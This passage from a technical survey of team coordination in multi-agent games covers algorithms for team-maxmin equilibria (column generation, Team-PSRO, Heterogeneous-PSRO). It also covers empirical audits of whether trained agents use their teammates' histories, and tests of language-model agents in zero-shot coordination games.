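| Game | Nodes in the original tree | Nodes in the belief game | Links in the team's graph | Graph with CFR | Older algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 4 cards | 601 | 45,049 | 6,711 | 0.01 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
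| Kuhn poker, 6 cards | 3,001 | 6,768,601 | 336,944 | 1.2 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Leduc poker, 4 ranks, 1 bet | 40,409 | 52,745,745 | 417,027 | 1.9 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Leduc poker, 5 ranks, 1 bet | 98,606 | 1,833,113,016 | 3,486,091 | 21 seconds | 28 minutes |
| Liar's Dice, three against three, two-sided dice | 524,225 | 5,879,066,753 | 457,795 | 15 seconds | Not applicable |

The merging helps most in Liar's Dice, where play goes on for many turns and many routes lead to the same belief. It doesn't reduce the number of prescriptions, so the graph grows quickly with the number of cards. With two actions, Ann can choose from 4,096 prescriptions on her first turn in twelve-card Kuhn poker and $2^{1326}$ in Texas hold'em. The measure $k$ described earlier captures this growth.

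Of the methods in this section, this one deals most directly with private information. It optimizes the code for bets together with the rest of the team's strategy, and it reaches the TMECor value to any desired precision. It requires writing down the full game tree, and players must always know how many moves have taken place.

### Growing a set of joint strategies

A team may have billions of joint plans but need only a few. Column generation, the older algorithm in the table, looks for those few. In the unequal coordination game with hidden moves, for example, the team earns 50 if all three players go left and 100 if all go right.

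1. The team starts with one plan, "both left". The opponent goes right.
2. The team's best joint reply is "both right", and it adds this plan to its set.
3. It solves the small game in which it may only draw from these two plans. The best lottery plays left with probability 2/3 and guarantees 33.3, and the opponent's best strategy also goes left with probability 2/3.
4. No joint plan earns more than 33.3 against that opponent, so the search stops.

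At each stage, the lottery guarantees the team a certain payoff, and the team's best joint reply to the opponent's current strategy gives an upper limit on what the team could guarantee. The true value lies between these two payoffs, so the search stops when they are equal, which proves that the answer is optimal.

The hard step is finding the best joint reply, which is NP-hard in games with private cards. In 2018, Celli and Gatti formulated it as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their program has one such variable for each final outcome of the game.

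In the same year, Farina and colleagues proposed **fictitious team-play**, which needs far fewer. It uses an auxiliary game in which a single player represents the team. This player first picks a complete plan for Bob and then plays Ann's part against the opponent, who can't see Bob's plan. The player has perfect recall because it acts only on what Ann would remember and its initial choice of Bob's plan. In the coordination game, the player first sets Bob to left or right and then moves Ann to the same side.

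Fictitious play works on this auxiliary game because the game has only two players. Unlike neural fictitious self-play, Farina and colleagues' method averages the team's whole joint strategies, so if the team has played "both left" and "both right", its average strategy randomizes only between those two.

The auxiliary game has a separate branch for every plan Bob could follow, so it is too large to write out in full except for tiny games. An integer program finds the best branch at each step, using one integer variable per sequence of Bob's actions and none for Ann's. In twelve-card Kuhn poker that makes about 96 integer variables, compared with 17,160 in Celli and Gatti's version. Even so, the largest games solved this way had about 800 information sets per player, according to Celli and colleagues.

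Zhang and colleagues point out another drawback of fictitious team-play, which is that it describes strategies by how likely they are to reach each final outcome, so the team needs a cumbersome extra step to turn these descriptions into instructions for playing. In their algorithm, each strategy in the set lets one teammate randomise privately while the others follow fixed plans, so the team can play it directly. They prove that the algorithm finishes after finitely many steps, although there are infinitely many such strategies, and report that it runs several orders of magnitude faster than earlier algorithms on large games.

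### Learning the best reply

*Team-PSRO for Learning Approximate TMECor in Large Team Games* (McAleer, Farina and colleagues, 2023) replaces the exact reply with a learned one, for games too large for integer programs. The method extends Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO), a two-player algorithm that follows the same loop as column generation but uses neural networks in place of plans. In each iteration, it plays the policies found so far against each other to estimate a table of payoffs, solves that table for a lottery on each side, and trains a new team policy against the opposing lottery. Before a real game, the team uses its shared signal to draw one policy from its own lottery.

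Team-PSRO needs only a simulator and a way to train a whole team together, not the game tree. But it loses the proof of optimality that comes with exact replies. The loop may stop because the team has reached the best strategy or because training missed a better reply.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games*, found a case in which Team-PSRO cannot find the equilibrium. In Team-PSRO, teammates share one policy, which limits the computation needed for training as the team grows. They tested it on a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors with two players on each side, each choosing *a* or *b*. A team plays Rock if both players choose *a*, Paper if the first chooses *a* and the second *b*, and Scissors if the first chooses *b*, whatever the second does.

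Suppose both teams start with Rock. The best reply is Paper, which requires the teammates to choose differently. With a shared policy, each chooses *a* with the same probability $x$. The team then plays Paper with probability $x(1-x)$ and Scissors with probability $1-x$, so its expected payoff against Rock is

$$x(1-x)-(1-x)=-(1-x)^2,$$

counting a win as 1 and a loss as $-1$. This is largest at $x=1$, which is Rock again. The loop therefore finds no improvement, although either team could win every game by playing Paper. Giving the shared network each player's number as an extra input, as Fu and colleagues did in StarCraft, would already let it represent Paper.

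Liu and colleagues' solution, Heterogeneous-PSRO, trains a separate policy for each teammate and updates them one after another. The reason for taking turns is an identity about payoffs. Let $V$ be the team's expected payoff under its current policies, $Q(a_1)$ its payoff if Ann switches to action $a_1$, and $Q(a_1,a_2)$ its payoff if Bob then switches to $a_2$ as well. The total gain splits into

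$$Q(a_1,a_2)-V=\big[Q(a_1)-V\big]+\big[Q(a_1,a_2)-Q(a_1)\big].$$

If Ann's change helps on its own, and Bob's helps given hers, the joint change helps too. If they update at the same time, the joint change may not help, because each may be adapting to what the other did before.

In the Rock-Paper-Scissors game, this method converged to playing the three options equally often, while Team-PSRO kept returning to Rock. In a matrix game where teammates have different actions, Team-PSRO's exploitability settled at about 2.95, while the new method's fell below one millionth. The new method also had lower exploitability on three StarCraft maps, and the margin grew with the size of the battle. In five-a-side simulated football, where nobody can compute exploitability, Liu and colleagues played the final teams against unseen opponents, and the new method's team had the better rating and goal difference.

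Steady improvement can still stop short of the best reply. Suppose the opponent always plays Scissors and the team's players both choose *b*, which is also Scissors. The best reply is Rock, with both on *a*. But if only the first player switches, the team plays Paper and loses, and if only the second switches, nothing changes. The team can therefore stay at a draw, while a shared policy could reach Rock. Liu and colleagues prove that their method is no more exploitable than Team-PSRO, but the proof relies on finding the best reply within the method's larger set of policies.

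*Leveraging Team Correlation for Approximating Equilibrium in Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* (2024) uses a similar sequential update and adds a setting that trades training speed against the payoffs of the final equilibrium.

Both methods use the shared draw to choose a team policy, so teammates can coordinate even if they never see each other move. When they do see moves, their networks may learn to react, but neither method has anything like a belief to guide that learning.

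A more recent version of the loop deals with an opponent who knows something the team doesn't. In *Beyond Bayesian Nash*, Aggarwal and How (2026) study capture-the-flag on a network of nodes, where the defending team knows where its flag is and the attackers have only a rough estimate, such as a 60 per cent chance that it is on the right and a 40 per cent chance that it is on the left. Attackers do badly by planning for these odds if the defenders can change them, but if they plan for the worst possible location, they may spend all their effort on the hardest one, however unlikely it is.

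Aggarwal and How instead minimise the largest regret across the flag locations that are reasonably likely under the original estimate. Regret is how much less the attackers earn than they could have earned if they had known the flag's location. The method solves each payoff table approximately for this goal and uses deep reinforcement learning to find new replies. The resulting attackers did substantially better in the worst case than attackers trained on the estimated odds.

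In their model, the attackers' policies depend on the whole team's observation history, so teammates don't have to infer private information from each other's moves.

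## Whether trained agents use the histories they observe

The Leduc poker networks of 2019 received the betting history and usually reached some coordination, but that doesn't show that they were reacting to their partner's bets. Researchers have since looked for such reactions directly, in games where a team has no opponent. (Some of these games include enemy soldiers, but the enemies are part of the environment and don't work out a reply to the team's strategy.)

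When a team has no opponent and chance gives no player private information, teammates who know the joint plan don't need to watch each other. An agent that ignores its teammates may therefore still be playing well.

### An audit of 37 scenarios

The largest of these studies is Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues' *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026). (A Dec-POMDP is the standard model of a team whose members each see only part of the situation.) They trained teams on 37 scenarios with IPPO and MAPPO, the two closely related methods that scored no better than chance on the XOR game. They used ten random seeds and both recurrent networks, which have a memory, and feed-forward networks, which receive only the current observation.

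Their first measure is the memory gap, the reward of the recurrent team minus that of the memoryless team. They counted memory as useful if the gap was significantly positive at the 5 per cent level and the recurrent agents' moves depended on their history.

The other measures are forms of mutual information. To detect history dependence, the researchers estimated how much an agent's history improves predictions of its move beyond what its current observation provides. The improvement is zero for an agent that reacts only to its current observation. To detect influence between teammates, they estimated how much one agent's past observations and actions improve predictions of a teammate's next move beyond what the teammate's own past provides.

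Such estimates are above zero even for unrelated data, so Tessera and colleagues shuffled each agent's actions within each episode, repeated the calculation, and counted only results above the average for the shuffled data.

| Games | Memory raised the reward | One agent's past helped predict another's move |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Particle Environments (agents moving on a plane) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
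| SMAX, original maps (StarCraft-style battles) | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, newer maps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax (agents controlling parts of one robot) | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi (a cooperative card game) | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked (two cooks sharing a kitchen) | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 (the same with a limited view) | 0 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| All | 16 of 37 | 30 of 37 |

History dependence appeared in all 37 scenarios, but memory raised the reward significantly in only 16. The contrast was greatest in Overcooked V2, where one cook's past always helped predict the other's next move but memory never raised the reward significantly.

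The count of 37 comes from a lenient test. A scenario passed if at least one agent in any of up to four training set-ups scored above the average for shuffled data, which would often happen by chance. The count of 16 may be too low, because recurrent networks can be harder to train. On one Overcooked layout, the recurrent team earned 220 fewer points than the memoryless one, and a gap that large could hide a real benefit from remembering.

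Another measure, which 26 scenarios passed, deserves less weight. It estimates how much a teammate's private information helps to predict an agent's move, given everything the agent has seen. For agents that choose separately, the true value is zero, because each agent's move depends only on its own information and random draws. Positive estimates must therefore come from limited data or from an incomplete summary of the agent's history. The influence measure in the table doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't condition on the agent's newest observation, which may contain the teammate's latest move.

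Hanabi is the most surprising case, because teammates' moves carry information by design. Players see everyone's cards except their own and learn about their own hand from a limited number of hints. Yet the recurrent teams scored only 0.279 more than the memoryless ones, a difference that was not significant. Tessera and colleagues attribute this to IPPO and MAPPO making little use of the recurrent networks. The observations may also contribute, since Hanabi programs commonly include the last move and what earlier hints revealed in every observation, which gives even a memoryless agent a summary of the history.

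The clearest positive results come from the Multi-Particle games. In one, agents must spread out over different landmarks but cannot communicate, so each has to notice where the others are heading. Memory raised the reward there by 2.5 points. In another, a speaker who knows the goal but cannot move sends short messages to a listener who can. Memory raised the reward in that game by 14.8 points, and the measured influence between teammates was the highest of the three games. It accounted for more than 15 per cent of the uncertainty about an agent's next move that remained after considering the agent's own past.

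Tessera and colleagues stress that their measures describe the behaviour these methods learned, and that a stronger or weaker method could give a different profile on the same scenario. So the audit doesn't show that 21 of the 37 scenarios can be played optimally without memory. The measures also detect statistical dependence but cannot establish its cause. If one cook sees a pot boil over a moment before the other does, the first cook's past helps to predict the second cook's next move, although neither is reacting to the other.

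### Conventions that bypass observation

The same group showed a year earlier that agents can do very well while ignoring their teammates. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game in which four agents repeatedly choose an action and predict the others' actions. Each agent sees what its two neighbours did in the previous step, and the team's reward is the accuracy of its predictions.

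"Blind" agents, which the researchers trained without any observations, did nearly as well as agents that received them, even though the game seems to require agents to study each other. The researchers then replaced two members of each trained team with agents following fixed rules.

| | Recurrent | Memoryless | Recurrent, blind | Memoryless, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four trained together | 9.97 | 9.59 | 8.94 | 9.23 |
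| Two replaced by fixed-rule agents | 4.80 | 4.04 | 4.57 | 4.62 |

Agents that learn together can make themselves predictable. If all four agents always choose action 3, each can predict the others without observing them. Even the agents that could observe the others made little use of this ability, since their actions had little mutual information with their observations or memory. The convention broke down as soon as two partners stopped following it, and observing them didn't help because training had not taught the agents to respond to what they observed.

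The researchers then trained new agents alongside two partners that stepped through fixed cycles of actions, starting each episode at a random point, so the agents could not settle on a convention with them in advance. Recurrent agents learned to identify the cycles and predict the next actions, memoryless agents did worse, and blind agents failed. The recurrent agents therefore relied on their history here, although the same kind of network had ignored it in the earlier training set-up.

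Adding an opponent would probably change the first set-up too. Conventions that make teammates predictable to each other also make them predictable to an opponent, so a team facing one has more reason to react to what it sees or to use a shared signal. Results from teams without an opponent may therefore understate how much a team with one would learn to use its history.

### Different partners, different uses of history

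Partners may determine what agents use their history for, as well as whether they use it. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, studied this in a game where two agents try to choose matching actions over twenty rounds, and each sees the other's last three actions. In one version, each pair of matching actions has a different payoff, so some conventions are better than others.

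Most agents trained only with partners who each stick to a single convention learned to follow, matching whatever the partner was doing within one to three rounds, even if it gave a low reward. Sriraman and colleagues added partners who could switch between some conventions but not all. Agents trained with this mixture first tried other actions for three to six rounds to find out whether the partner would move to a better convention.

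With partners who could adapt, the probing agents scored 52.6 on a normalised scale, while agents from a standard method that trains only against fixed partners scored 24.0. With partners who could not adapt, the probing agents scored slightly lower, 36.6 against 37.4, because they used a few rounds to probe. Both kinds of agent had recurrent networks and saw the same three actions.

### Giving agents their teammates' actions

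An agent may fail to adapt because it can't see what its partner is doing. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation in Overcooked V2, where each cook sees only a small area. The study used in-context learners, networks meant to adapt by reading the record of play so far, without changing their weights. One type, Algorithm Distillation, learns to imitate how other agents improved over many episodes. The other, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, learns to predict expert actions from examples of play.

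The learners trained on records of play with 80 different partners, all produced by reinforcement learning. The researchers then paired them with new, hand-written partners. The learners' scores stayed flat over 100 episodes with the same partner.

Jing and colleagues next trained versions that also received the partner's true actions as input. The table shows scores averaged over four types of partner on the three kitchen layouts they used for this test.

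| Layout | Method | Without partner's actions | With partner's actions | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test wide | Algorithm Distillation | −7.9 | −3.6 | 0.0 |
| | Decision-Pretrained Transformer | −15.9 | −11.8 | 0.0 |
| Demo wide | Algorithm Distillation | 5.5 | 6.7 | 0.2 |
| | Decision-Pretrained Transformer | 9.1 | 9.4 | 0.2 |
| Cramped down (not seen in training) | Algorithm Distillation | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
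| | Decision-Pretrained Transformer | 0.6 | 1.4 | 4.3 |

Five of the six averages rose, but most of the gains were small compared with the variation between partners, and on two of the layouts a random agent still did better. Extending the learners' available history from 250 to 2,000 steps didn't help consistently, and larger networks brought only modest gains.

Jing and colleagues conclude that the learners cannot connect a partner's actions to an intention. Their results are consistent with this, but other explanations are possible. An agent that scores below random play is also making mistakes unrelated to its partner, such as delivering the wrong dish, which the game penalises. The learners also trained with only one kind of partner, so they had little experience of the differences they later needed to recognise. The test does show that missing information was not the main obstacle.

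### Partners who go out of view

*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite problem, in which an agent must act on a history with gaps. In its main test, a cooking game called Burrito, each player sees a seven-by-seven-cell window, and the partner often walks out of it. This differs from Hanabi, where the rules hide certain cards but every move is visible.

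Yang and colleagues added a second recurrent network to the agent and trained it to estimate, from the agent's own observations, where the partner is and what it will do next. During training, they compared these estimates with the partner's true position and actions. During play, the agent receives only its own observations and the estimates. They also improved the method that generates practice partners, and tested each change separately with twelve partners that were new to the agents.

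| Practice partners | Without partner estimates | With partner estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Standard generator | 163.3 | 183.1 |
| Improved generator | 181.6 | 249.0 |

The agent without estimates already had a recurrent network and could in principle have inferred the same things from the same observations, but it did not learn to do so when trained only on the team's reward. With the standard generator, the gain of about 20 could be due to chance, since the standard errors are 10.6 and 12.3. With the improved generator, the gain is much larger than the uncertainty.

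Yang and colleagues then set the estimates in the trained agent to zero, leaving the rest of the network and its observations unchanged. The agent earned less reward, and the loss was greatest with the partners who were out of sight most often. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the input and observed the effect. It also shows that implicit coordination is possible in some partially observable games. An agent that misses a move may see its consequences later and can use its memory to infer part of what it missed.

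### The trampoline and the tiger

Sometimes an agent can see a teammate's move but has difficulty understanding why they made it. Hu, Sokota and colleagues (2022) designed a small game to isolate this difficulty in *Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination*. Alice stands on a balcony and wants to get down. Bob stands below next to a lever that releases either a trampoline or a tiger. Alice can see which it is and chooses whether to jump. Bob sees only whether she jumped, then chooses whether to pull the lever. The team earns 1 if she jumps and he releases the trampoline, and receives a large penalty for a fall or a tiger attack.

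In the experiments, the lever releases a trampoline one time in ten. If Alice never jumps and Bob never pulls the lever, the team earns 0. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither can do better by changing alone. Alice falls if she jumps when Bob hasn't pulled the lever, and Bob usually releases a tiger if he pulls it without any information.

The best plan is for Alice to jump whenever there is a trampoline and for Bob to pull the lever whenever she jumps, which earns 0.1 on average. Bob can work this out from the rules. Alice knows what the lever does, and she would have no reason to jump if it released a tiger, so a jump must mean there is a trampoline.

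A learner cannot reason this way at the start of training, because its partner's moves don't yet mean anything. When Alice jumps at random, nine out of ten of her jumps happen when there is a tiger, so Bob learns not to pull after a jump. Alice's jumps then always end in a fall, so she stops jumping. After a jump, a trampoline would be as likely as a tiger only if Alice were nine times as likely to jump when there is a trampoline as when there is a tiger.

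Hu and colleagues ran MAPPO with 20 seeds and QMIX with 24 settings. Two of the MAPPO runs found the best plan, giving an average reward of 0.01. None of the QMIX runs found it, and their average reward was 0. Nearly all the other runs learned to do nothing. The game is perfectly observable, since Bob sees Alice's only move and only the chance outcome is hidden from him. Separate policies can represent the best plan, so the lost reward is due entirely to a failure of learning.

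Hu and colleagues' own method, IMPROVISED, computes the plan instead of learning it by trial and error. Alice and Bob start from a strategy they both know, such as doing nothing, and each computes which unexpected action by Alice and subsequent reply by Bob would improve on it most. Alice takes the unexpected action only if what she sees makes it worthwhile. Bob recognises it because the known strategy never includes it. The method found the best plan every time.

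The same kind of inference occurs in Hanabi, where experienced players call it a finesse. The first player gives the third player a hint that seems to mean "play this card", although the card would fail. The second player realizes that the hint makes sense only if they have just drawn the card that must come first, and plays it without having seen it. Hu and colleagues found that three agents trained by reinforcement learning never did this on their own. An agent trained to imitate human players did it once in 1,183 situations where it would have worked. With IMPROVISED added, this imitation agent performed a finesse in 51 or 62 of 200 such situations, depending on the version. Its average score over full games rose from 17.8 to 23.5 out of 25, mostly through other unexpected moves. The trained policies were therefore using much less information from their teammates' moves than was available.

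### Language models as teammates

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, gave the trampoline game to language models. Their "code agents" read the rules and wrote a program that played both roles, and the researchers then paired Alice's part of one program with Bob's part of another. In this version the lever released a tiger half the time, but the models didn't know the odds. A range of models found the best plan because they could reason about Alice's and Bob's moves together from the written rules, whereas MAPPO and QMIX had to discover both players' parts of the plan through play.

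The models did much worse in a game called Cat and Dog. Alice sees a cat or a dog that a wall hides from Bob. She can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, both without penalty, or remove the wall for a penalty of 5. Bob then earns the team 10 for naming the right animal and loses 10 for naming the wrong one. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

In Cat and Dog, the light can mean "cat" or "dog", and either code earns 10 if the players agree on it. Removing the wall always earns 5. If the two players interpret the light the same way with probability $c$, using it earns $10c-10(1-c)=20c-10$ on average, which beats 5 only if $c$ is above 3/4. In the trampoline game only one interpretation of a jump makes sense, but nothing here favours one code over the other, so Bob can see the light and still not know what it means.

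The code agents usually chose a code anyway. Hayler and colleagues then gave every agent the same written principle of avoiding actions that depend on an arbitrary convention. The table shows average scores over five models.

| Pairing | Without the principle | With the principle |
|---|---|---|
| A program with itself | 9.75 | 5.50 |
| Two programs by the same model | 2.41 | 4.55 |
| Programs by different models | −0.51 | 4.46 |

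Text agents, which choose one action at a time, had similar trouble. Two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50, and two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75. Several models, playing Alice, turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so Bob learned nothing from it. More reasoning didn't reliably help. It lowered GPT-5 mini's score from 3.23 to 0.86, but with it Claude Opus 5 removed the wall in 74 per cent of games, up from 0. These scores may not hold for the stronger models that have appeared since.

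When the players repeat a game like this for ten rounds, they can use the early rounds to settle on a code. Copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 out of 100 and copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7, far above the 50 they would earn by always revealing the answer, so these models can use a shared history when it helps them. When given the written principle that made them safer with a stranger, both scored exactly 50, because they revealed the answer in every round and never formed a code.

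### What the 2019 claim can and cannot promise

Celli and colleagues wrote that conditioning policies on observed histories "allows for" some implicit coordination in perfectly observable games. Observation makes this coordination possible, but whether it happens depends on training. In the trampoline game, seeing Alice's move is enough to reach the best outcome, but only two of twenty MAPPO runs reached it, although all had the same observations. Implicit coordination happened more often when agents practised with partners they had to figure out, or when the researchers trained them explicitly to predict their partners.

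It is unclear how far this carries over to teams that face an opponent. An opponent punishes conventions that ignore observations, which should push teammates to react to each other. But if the opponent sees the same moves, reacting to them is worth less, so teammates may gain less from learning to do so. Researchers could test this by adapting Yang and colleagues' method of altering one input. In a trained poker team, they could replace the partner's bets in one player's input with bets from another hand and measure how much the team's worst-case payoff falls.
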